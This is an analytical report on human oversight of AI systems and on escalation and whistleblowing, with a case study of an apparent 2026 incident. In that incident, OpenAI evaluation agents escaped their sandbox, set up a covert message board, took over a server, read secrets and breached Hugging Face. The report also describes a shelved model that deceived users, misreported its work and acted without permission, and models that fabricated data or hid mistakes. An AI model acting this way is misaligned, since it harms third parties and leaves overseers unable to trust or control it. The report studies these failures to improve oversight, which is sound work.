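Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers often miss errors, sometimes add their own, and can create an illusion of control. They respond that organisations have to design oversight deliberately, with trained people, suitable tools and clear responsibilities.

They also distinguish between jobs that an overseer might do. The easiest is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Detecting wrong outputs is harder. The hardest is to work with the system so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A recruiter who reads applications by hand when the tool breaks down doesn't have to be better than the tool. Most of Green's evidence concerns the harder jobs.

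Gaube and colleagues also want to spread oversight over several people. Besides someone who checks individual outputs, they want developers to watch how the system behaves over time and compliance officers to enforce legal duties. This is a strong reply for some faults, such as the hiring tool's age gap. No recruiter could discover that gap from single applications, because each rejection may look reasonable, but someone with a month of results could see it at once.

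Green agrees that better design might help. One promising method is to have people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts better design can solve the problem, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm when it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes a framework but does not test whether the framework reduces harm. But the paper defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, so anyone who adopts the framework has to measure whether their oversight does this. The practical disagreement with Green is therefore fairly small.

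For three months, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used in a university statistics course. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether it made any difference. A new filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples gave them a sense of community, but they remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the feedback was used to update the assistant only once during the study, and no interface can show people an effect that their work doesn't have. That point holds even though eight tutors are a small sample.

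### Two experiments and a field result

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people can improve on a risk score. They used American court records to build a score that predicted whether a defendant, if released before trial, would miss court or be arrested again. They recruited 554 people online to judge 25 defendants each. Some saw only a short profile of each defendant, while others also saw the score.

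| | Profile only | Profile and score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Share of harmless defendants rated high-risk | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

"Harmless" means that the defendant came to court and was not arrested again. The score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. They departed from it in 59% of their predictions, and on balance their changes made the predictions worse. They raised the predicted risk above the score 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% of the time for white defendants. The more confident participants were also less accurate.

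The participants were not judges, and the profiles contained the same five facts that the score used, plus race and gender. The participants therefore had almost no useful information beyond what the score already used. The experiment is good evidence that people rarely improve a score by reconsidering the same facts, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers with additional information, such as a recruiter who has telephoned an applicant's former employer.

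In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions from the AI.

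GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without its suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer it gave. After their research, their confidence in the AI's answer had risen on average even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support.

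The participants were not experts, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker among expert reviewers. But the participants had more than thirty times as long as a recruiter with 36 seconds. Extra time does little to help reviewers who don't know enough to recognise a mistake.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outscored both the AI alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants may have answered themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. That strategy raises the joint score, but nobody checks the AI on the questions where it knows more than the person, so a good joint score doesn't prove oversight.

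People in the field can also disagree with an algorithm often. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which began requiring judges in 2011 to consider a risk score before deciding on pretrial release. The score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share of defendants whom judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back, so judges must have rejected the recommendation for at least 55% of defendants. They had the authority to disagree, but the figure does not show whether they were right. Green considers such overrides harmful because they keep more people in jail, while a judge might answer that the score leaves out things that matter.

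### Overseeing agents

The overseer of an AI agent has to judge a long series of steps as well as a result. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer consists of two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read.

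Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a serious fault. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

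A well-chosen cue can save some of this reading. For a task on leg movements, the lead researcher looked at a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. But the graph could still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen when data moves between a program that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

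Passi and Singh found that agent developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but neglect the information people need to use them. A prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. They also warn that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because people stop expecting mistakes. Their fieldwork cannot show how common these problems are, but the fly case is a good reason to test whether overseers notice faulty methods as well as wrong answers.

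### Planting errors to test a reviewer

An employer can test its recruiter by hiding known errors among ordinary cases, much as one would test an AI reviewer. It starts with 1,000 of the hiring tool's decisions that experienced recruiters have checked without time pressure and found correct. It then changes 20 of them so the tool appears to reject applicants who deserve an interview. The recruiter reviews all 1,000 at the usual pace of 100 an hour, and the employer makes sure no test decision reaches an applicant.

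Here are four results the employer might get:

| How the recruiter works | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Reads carefully | 16 | 10 | 2.6% | 14 |
| Overrides at random | 1 | 25 | 2.6% | 44 |
| Distrusts the tool | 18 | 282 | 30% | 284 |

The careful recruiter and the random one override the tool equally often, but only the careful one improves on its decisions. The distrustful recruiter catches the most errors but also leaves by far the most wrong decisions. Counting all wrong decisions equally is crude, since an unnecessary interview takes an hour and a wrongful rejection may deprive someone of a job. The employer should decide before the test how many false alarms it will accept for each error caught.

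In everyday work, nobody knows how many of the tool's decisions are wrong. If e is the share of wrong decisions, c the share of those that the recruiter catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the recruiter overrides, then

override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

A low override rate can mean that the tool makes few errors or that the recruiter misses most of them. Suppose the recruiter raises no false alarms and overrides 0.9% of decisions. In 1,000 decisions, the tool might have made 10 errors, of which the recruiter caught 9, or 100 errors, of which the recruiter also caught 9. The employer can tell these cases apart by planting errors, because it then knows e and can count the recruiter's catches and false alarms.

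Green reports that British and European data-protection guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a reasonable warning sign, but the agreement rate is a bad target because a recruiter who has to override the algorithm more often can do so at random.

A test with twenty errors gives only a rough measure of the recruiter's catch rate. If the recruiter catches 16, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Catching none would be more conclusive, because someone who normally catches one error in five would miss all twenty only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰).

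To find out which condition is missing, the employer can repeat the test with fresh cases and allow three minutes for each. If the recruiter catches 5 errors at 36 seconds per case and 16 at three minutes, the quota is the problem. If the extra time makes no difference, the recruiter probably lacks information or competence.

An outside reviewer can test whether the recruiter has the authority to overturn a rejection and whether they are afraid to disagree. The reviewer asks the recruiter to note every doubt on a form that managers do not see, and then follows each case to its outcome. Suppose the recruiter doubts 16 of the planted errors and overrides 9, but only 5 of those applicants would get an interview. Something discouraged the recruiter from acting on the other 7 doubts, perhaps a sales-style target or the extra paperwork. In 4 of the 9 overrides, someone else or the software restored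 the rejection.

If a recruiter can only intervene, whoever runs the test should also record when each intervention happened. If rejections go out at midnight, an error the recruiter spots the next morning counts as a miss unless the employer can still reverse the rejection.

Recruiters should know that such tests take place, but not when, and their individual results should not affect their pay. Otherwise they may override anything doubtful to protect themselves. Even then, the test may overstate how well they catch real errors, which may be rarer or less obvious than the planted ones. If the catch rate stays low after the employer improves the conditions, the employer should stop counting the recruiter as a safeguard and decide whether the tool is good enough to use without one.

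## Checking whether findings reach people who can act

A recruiter who overturns an unfair rejection helps one applicant. If she suspects that the hiring tool marks down everyone over fifty, she needs the head of personnel to suspend it. Suppose she tells her team leader, who tells an analyst, who writes a summary for the head of personnel. If the finding has an 80% chance of surviving each handover intact, it reaches the head of personnel intact about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

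If the recruiter could also write to the head of personnel directly, with the same 80% chance, the figure would rise to about 90%. That assumes the two routes fail independently, which they won't if her description is unclear, because then everyone gets the same weak account.

A finding can get lost in five ways:

| How the finding is lost | With the hiring tool | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
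| Nobody recognises its importance | The team leader puts three odd rejections down to coincidence. | Who decided that it didn't matter, and what they knew |
| A summary softens it | "12% against 30%" becomes "some variation between groups". | Each summary against the original |
| It goes to someone without power | The recruiter writes to the vendor's helpdesk. | What the recipient could have stopped |
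| It arrives after the decision | The analysis is ready a week after the employer renews the contract. | The date of the finding and the date of the decision |
| Confidentiality blocks it | The vendor's auditor may not show the employer the age results. | Who needed the finding, and who received it |

To trace a finding, the reviewer collects every message about it and notes the sender, recipient, date, wording and reply. The reviewer should also work backward from the decision, asking the head of personnel what they knew on the day they renewed the contract. The reviewer should include some findings that never reached senior management, since people at the company will most easily remember those that did.

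### OpenAI's path to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published enough detail about the weeks before the attack to trace its warnings in part. Its report gives times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. | The report's account of May does not say. | Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials, in unrelated work. |
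| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the ExploitGym evaluation and its agents' message board. | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. | Agents had gained administrator access to a server the day before. |
| 4–6 July | The server crashed, and responders found that someone had taken it over. | They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker. | The agents' communication mattered more than leaders realised. |
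| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed. | Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July. |
| 11–13 July | | | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. | OpenAI's agents were the attackers. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led back to ExploitGym. | Responders began stopping the runs and, the next day, told Hugging Face. | |

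OpenAI recognised the breach about nine days after it began and a week after it ended. Not For Private Gain points out that the systems that monitor agents' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these evaluations.

The clearest loss of information was between the responders and their leaders. The responders knew of the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to their leaders in early July. Either nobody told the leaders, or the account they received did not make this clear. The on-call staff's notes would probably show which happened, but OpenAI has not published them.

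Information may also have been lost earlier. The team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May had information that would have made the June alert look more serious, but the public account doesn't show that anyone connected the two.

By 5 July, the responders had found a serious compromise, which they handled as a software flaw. They were right to fix it and report it to the software's maker, but repairing the server did not explain why agents in a test had attacked it, or stop them from looking for another weakness. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

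Even the last response was slow compared with the agents. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's storage.

### What was knowable at the time

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. To show that OpenAI ignored the signs rather than missed them, the state would need evidence that someone understood the warning, could have stopped the tests and chose not to. The published timeline fits missed or misjudged signs better, but it comes from OpenAI, the defendant. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent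 Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But nobody on 27 June could have known that agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later, and stopping that one run would not have prevented the attack, which came from evaluations that OpenAI ran after 7 July.

The decision to resume is harder to defend, because the company already knew that someone had taken over an internal server during a hacking test. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican leading a Senate inquiry, called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. That may be too harsh on staff who believed they had fixed the vulnerability. But a longer pause would have prevented the attack in the form it took, and would only have delayed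 some internal tests.

It is less clear what acting in May would have achieved. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July message board ran on a model trained while the earlier board and the internet access were available. That training might have taught the model to look for such channels, but OpenAI's account does not establish this.

In hindsight, reviewers can also easily overlook the alerts that led nowhere. If OpenAI's responders had seen two hundred similar alerts that spring and all the others were harmless, their advice on 27 June would look more reasonable than if they had seen three. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many comparable alerts there were and how many led to a pause. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it gives no breakdown that would provide these figures.

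OpenAI later replayed the records of the incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, and the replay tested only the alert, not how people would respond to it. In June, people also received an alert and decided it didn't require them to stop anything.

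In a real incident on 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection had improved greatly since July, so most of the remaining delay came between the alert and the stop.

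### Whether the Safety and Security Committee has real power

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the company's non-profit parent, is the body best placed to overrule the company on safety. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release. These powers come from agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

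There is some evidence that the committee uses these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that it had often asked for more information before a final review, which had also delayed models. A purely symbolic committee would be unlikely to delay releases this way. His statement that the committee met no pushback is harder to interpret. It could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked the company to give up much. Nobody has published which models were delayed, for how long or why.

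The main argument against the committee is that it lacks the time and information to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them with oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grantmaking organisation. That is an odd description of a body that is supposed to be able to stop the company, but it is weak evidence about the committee because he was answering a question about research staff.

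The overlap between the non-profit's board and the company's has shrunk only slightly. Since AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September, two of the non-profit's eleven directors have had no seat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company. OpenAI therefore met the agreements' late-October deadline for a second such director. The other nine still have duties to both organisations, and two of them run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

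A power to halt releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face incident, because the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which might cover internal tests. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of those words.

No public record shows whether anyone told the committee about the internet access in May, the alert in June or the server takeover in July. OpenAI says the committee oversees its safety practices and that its repairs went through its usual safety governance, but those repairs came after the incident.

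OpenAI has to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and could use it to explain what the committee knew. Not For Private Gain found no such report in September, and none appears to have been published by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The committee therefore seems to have real power over releases, but its power over internal testing is unproven. The minutes of its meetings between late May and 7 July would show whether it had a chance to act, because its formal powers made no difference in those weeks if it received no warning.

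### The finding that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, internal test results led OpenAI to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

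Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. But Mint reports that the model was less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company announced its decision the day before its developer conference, where it had launched products in previous years, so holding the model back probably had a commercial cost.

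The finding about Astra had a much easier path to people who could act than the June warnings did. A release was already planned, the tests measured the model against a standard, and the results arrived before the launch date, with a senior person responsible for them. The on-call staff on 27 June had an unexpected alert, no release to block and, as far as OpenAI's report shows, no rule for when to stop a test. Companies need a way to handle findings that turn up outside a scheduled review, since these are the most likely to have no recipient.

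Astra is still only one case, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. Two senators had written to the company that month, and its chief executive had just endorsed a call for slower development. The news reports attribute the decision to internal testing and do not mention the Safety and Security Committee, so the case is evidence about OpenAI's safety team more than about independent oversight.

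A correct outside finding can still come too late to act on. The UK AI Security Institute found that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This result could have influenced the model's release only if OpenAI received it beforehand, and Mint does not report when OpenAI received it. Anyone who cites such a test as a safeguard should give the date the developer received the result and the date the model was released.

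### Findings that did not reach outsiders in time

Sometimes the people who need a finding work outside the company. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected model behaviour, at least three of which it had discovered on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one, a model that could not find some earnings figures made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. In another, discovered on 9 July, models in the GPT-5.6 series had tried during training to hide mistakes from users. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by late August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so its users learned of this only after its release.

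OpenAI used to wait until it had several incidents to report together. Under a framework published on 16 September, it promises to report them sooner, even before it has fully fixed the behaviour. According to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, AI companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

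California's complaint describes a more serious kind of withholding, from an authority that can ask a court to order changes. The state says it subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its incidents and received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the state. Both accounts could be true, because a long report on one incident can tell the public a lot and still leave the state without what it needs to judge the other 80 or so.

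The need to keep unrepaired weaknesses secret is a reason to give a regulator the details in confidence, but only a weak reason to redact them. Governments can also keep their own test results from people who need them. If a public institute classifies its evaluation of a model, a hospital or ministry about to buy it may never learn that the model failed. The institute could still tell the buyer that a relevant result exists and name an official cleared to read it and advise on the purchase.

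### Five checks on an escalation route

OpenAI's report includes a plan for handling future warnings. The table compares it with what a reviewer should look for in any company.

| Check | What the rules should state | What OpenAI's plan provides |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | Which person or post receives a warning, and who stands in for them | OpenAI will specify which teams must take part. |
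| Deadline | How soon the recipient must decide, and what happens if they don't | OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of an urgent page, they are expected to pause the activity. |
| Written reply | What the recipient decided and why | The plan does not mention one. |
| Power to stop | Who can stop the system, and who can restart it | Responders to urgent pages can end an experiment. OpenAI will clarify who decides on pauses and restarts. |
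| Route past a blocked manager | Whom to contact if the usual recipient refuses or does not answer | The plan does not mention one. |

Findings should go to a role with a deputy rather than to a named person, because people leave and companies reorganise. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. There is no evidence that this caused anyone to miss a warning, but a reviewer should check that every address on the escalation list still works.

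A deadline needs a default action in case nobody responds in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a good one: the activity should pause if nobody can explain the alert. If the September escape triggered an urgent page, stopping the run two and a half hours later looks well outside that rule, unless staff had a reason to let it continue. For the hiring tool, the deadline could be two working days, after which the tool stops sending rejections until someone replies.

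A written reply needs only a few lines. On 27 June it might have read: "Agents are using an internal server to communicate. We are not stopping the run because..." The on-call staff would have had to give a reason, and a leader who read the reply would have known about the message board before evaluations resumed. The reply should go back to the person who raised the concern, who can then correct it if it understates the problem.

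The power to stop an AI system has to work technically as well as on paper. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before resigning, has described a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. In November the company introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. A reviewer should ask to see such a tool stop a harmless test run, and time how long it takes.

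A responder should pause a test when the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm is greater than the cost of pausing. If pausing for a day costs $10,000 and a breach would cost $5 million, a responder should pause when the chance of a breach is above 0.2%. The main objection to letting junior staff pause tests is that they will do it too often. But few people can judge a chance that small, so it is safer to let any responder pause a test and require a senior person to approve the restart in writing. On 7 July, this rule would have forced someone to explain why the agents would not try again.

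The last check matters when the manager who receives a warning blocks it, perhaps because they are also responsible for the launch date. The alternative route should lead outside that manager's reporting line, to internal audit or a board committee with staff to read what arrives. A reviewer can test the route, with the agreement of someone at the top, by having an employee raise a realistic concern and arranging for the first manager not to answer. The reviewer then records whether the concern reaches a person who can stop the system and how long that takes.

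## Protecting people who report problems

An escalation route works only if people dare to use it. Suppose ten engineers at the hiring tool's vendor know about the fifth fairness test, and each has a 30% chance of telling an outside reviewer. The chance that at least one of them does is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the vendor dismisses one engineer and the other nine are still as likely to speak, the chance is 96%. But if the dismissal frightens the others so that each has only a 5% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does falls to 37% (1 − 0.95⁹).

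When a company dismisses someone who reported a problem, nearly all the damage to oversight comes from warning colleagues not to report problems themselves. A dismissal can therefore harm oversight even when the company had a good reason for it, if the remaining staff cannot tell what the reason was.

Employees can lose their jobs, their shares in the company or the right to criticise it. A company can also put pressure on outsiders by withdrawing a reviewer's access, closing a researcher's account or threatening to sue. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter. The group had been campaigning for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

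In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the non-profits, said the subpoena also asked for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Answering a subpoena can take a small organisation weeks of work, and its sources may become afraid to write to it, even if the subpoena has a proper purpose.

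### Silence clauses and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from such promises and said it would not cancel their vested shares.

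That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that allows open criticism, provided it protects trade secrets
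- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed

The following month, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop them from doing so, and in October 2024 it published its whistleblowing policy.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has since enacted parts of the first two requests. It bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The fourth request has made the least progress, since SB 53 does not protect employees who take concerns to journalists.

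### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

The background was a dispute about new model designs that reason with less written explanation and so are harder to monitor. The most detailed account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Balesni had argued inside OpenAI for an agreement between companies to avoid such designs. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used such a design. OpenAI began looking for the source of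 the leak and suspected the three of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators.

Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly on the point |
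|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still being written. | Staff were not approved to use Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations. | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared. | The mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. |
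| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. | The access itself was not a problem. |

OpenAI's general account is that an investigation found the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, encourages critical debate about safety and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the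 company's commitment to safety*.

The researchers say these reasons were pretexts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and that he believed these warnings were why he was fired. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being The Information's source and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

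Balesni later raised a third possibility, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Part of him hoped it had been "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people. In that case, OpenAI might have believed a false accusation.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled or which rules they broke, and nobody has publicly identified The Information's source. The disappearing messages, once deleted, can't prove a leak or clear the people who wrote them. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That may be true, but a company could reasonably want a record of its contact with an outside investigator.

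OpenAI's handling of the dismissals is easier to judge. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish details. But privacy does not explain why it gave the researchers themselves no written reasons, especially since Balesni has invited the company to write to them. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, could read the investigation file in confidence and state whether their safety work contributed to their dismissal.

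Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute. But the fear would be understandable, because an employee who hears only that three people broke "clear policies" cannot know which conversations are still safe.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. According to their letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast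 for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers cited the New York Times for this account and complained that OpenAI had left the episode out of an earlier reply to Congress.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That did not happen, and METR signed its agreement in November. But under Apollo's rules on talking to staff, an employee whom OpenAI has not approved can hardly bring Apollo a complaint in confidence.

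### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employer rarely writes down that it is dismissing someone for raising a concern. It also holds most of the evidence, including messages between managers and records of how it treated other people. In much of the United States it can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and if it wants one, it can often find a broken rule by searching several years of emails.

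Timing is the usual clue that a dismissal was retaliation, but it is weak evidence when the person dismissed is a safety researcher. If someone's job is to raise concerns every month, any dismissal will come within a month of one. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies this, and the timing is consistent with either explanation.

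Many whistleblower laws address this by dividing the proof into two steps. Under SB 53, as published by FindLaw, the employee first has to show that retaliation for a protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the employer's action, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer then has to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is well above "more likely than not" but below the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial.

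Suppose Ana tests models for hacking risks at a large AI developer in California.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Ana emails a work document to her private address, which breaks company rules. |
| 2 March | She tells her manager and the state's Attorney General that the company skipped a test promised in its published safety framework. |
| 5 March | The manager asks the security team to search her account. |
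| 20 March | The team finds the January email. |
| 27 March | The company dismisses her for mishandling information. |

If Ana had to prove that her report was the real reason for her dismissal, she might well lose, because she did break the rule. Under the contributing-factor test, the search of 5 March is her best evidence. The manager knew about the report and ordered the search three days later, and without the search the company might never have found the email.

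The company now has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. It would have a good defence if a routine scan already under way in February would have caught the email and it had dismissed all six other employees caught doing the same thing that year. If those six got a written warning, it would probably lose. A reviewer who suspects retaliation should therefore ask what started the investigation and what happened to other people who broke the same rule.

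If Ana had reported anonymously and her manager did not know the report was hers, she could not show that it contributed. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove, so an anonymous reporter should keep a dated copy of the report and of anything that suggests the company has identified them.

The test also applies only to reports that the law covers. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them they were dismissed over their contact with outside safety organisations. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues, which do not include METR. Even if a court accepted their account of what they were told, that contact alone would probably not be a protected report. Their internal warnings about monitoring might be protected, if they had reasonable cause to believe the danger was serious enough.

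### The protections in December 2026

| | Who is covered | Which concerns count | To whom one may report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** (in force) | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for breaches of law only | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees; fine of up to $10,000 |
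| **EU rules** (in force) | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others with a work connection; also relatives and colleagues at risk | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Internal channels, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Presumption of retaliation, interim relief and compensation under national law |
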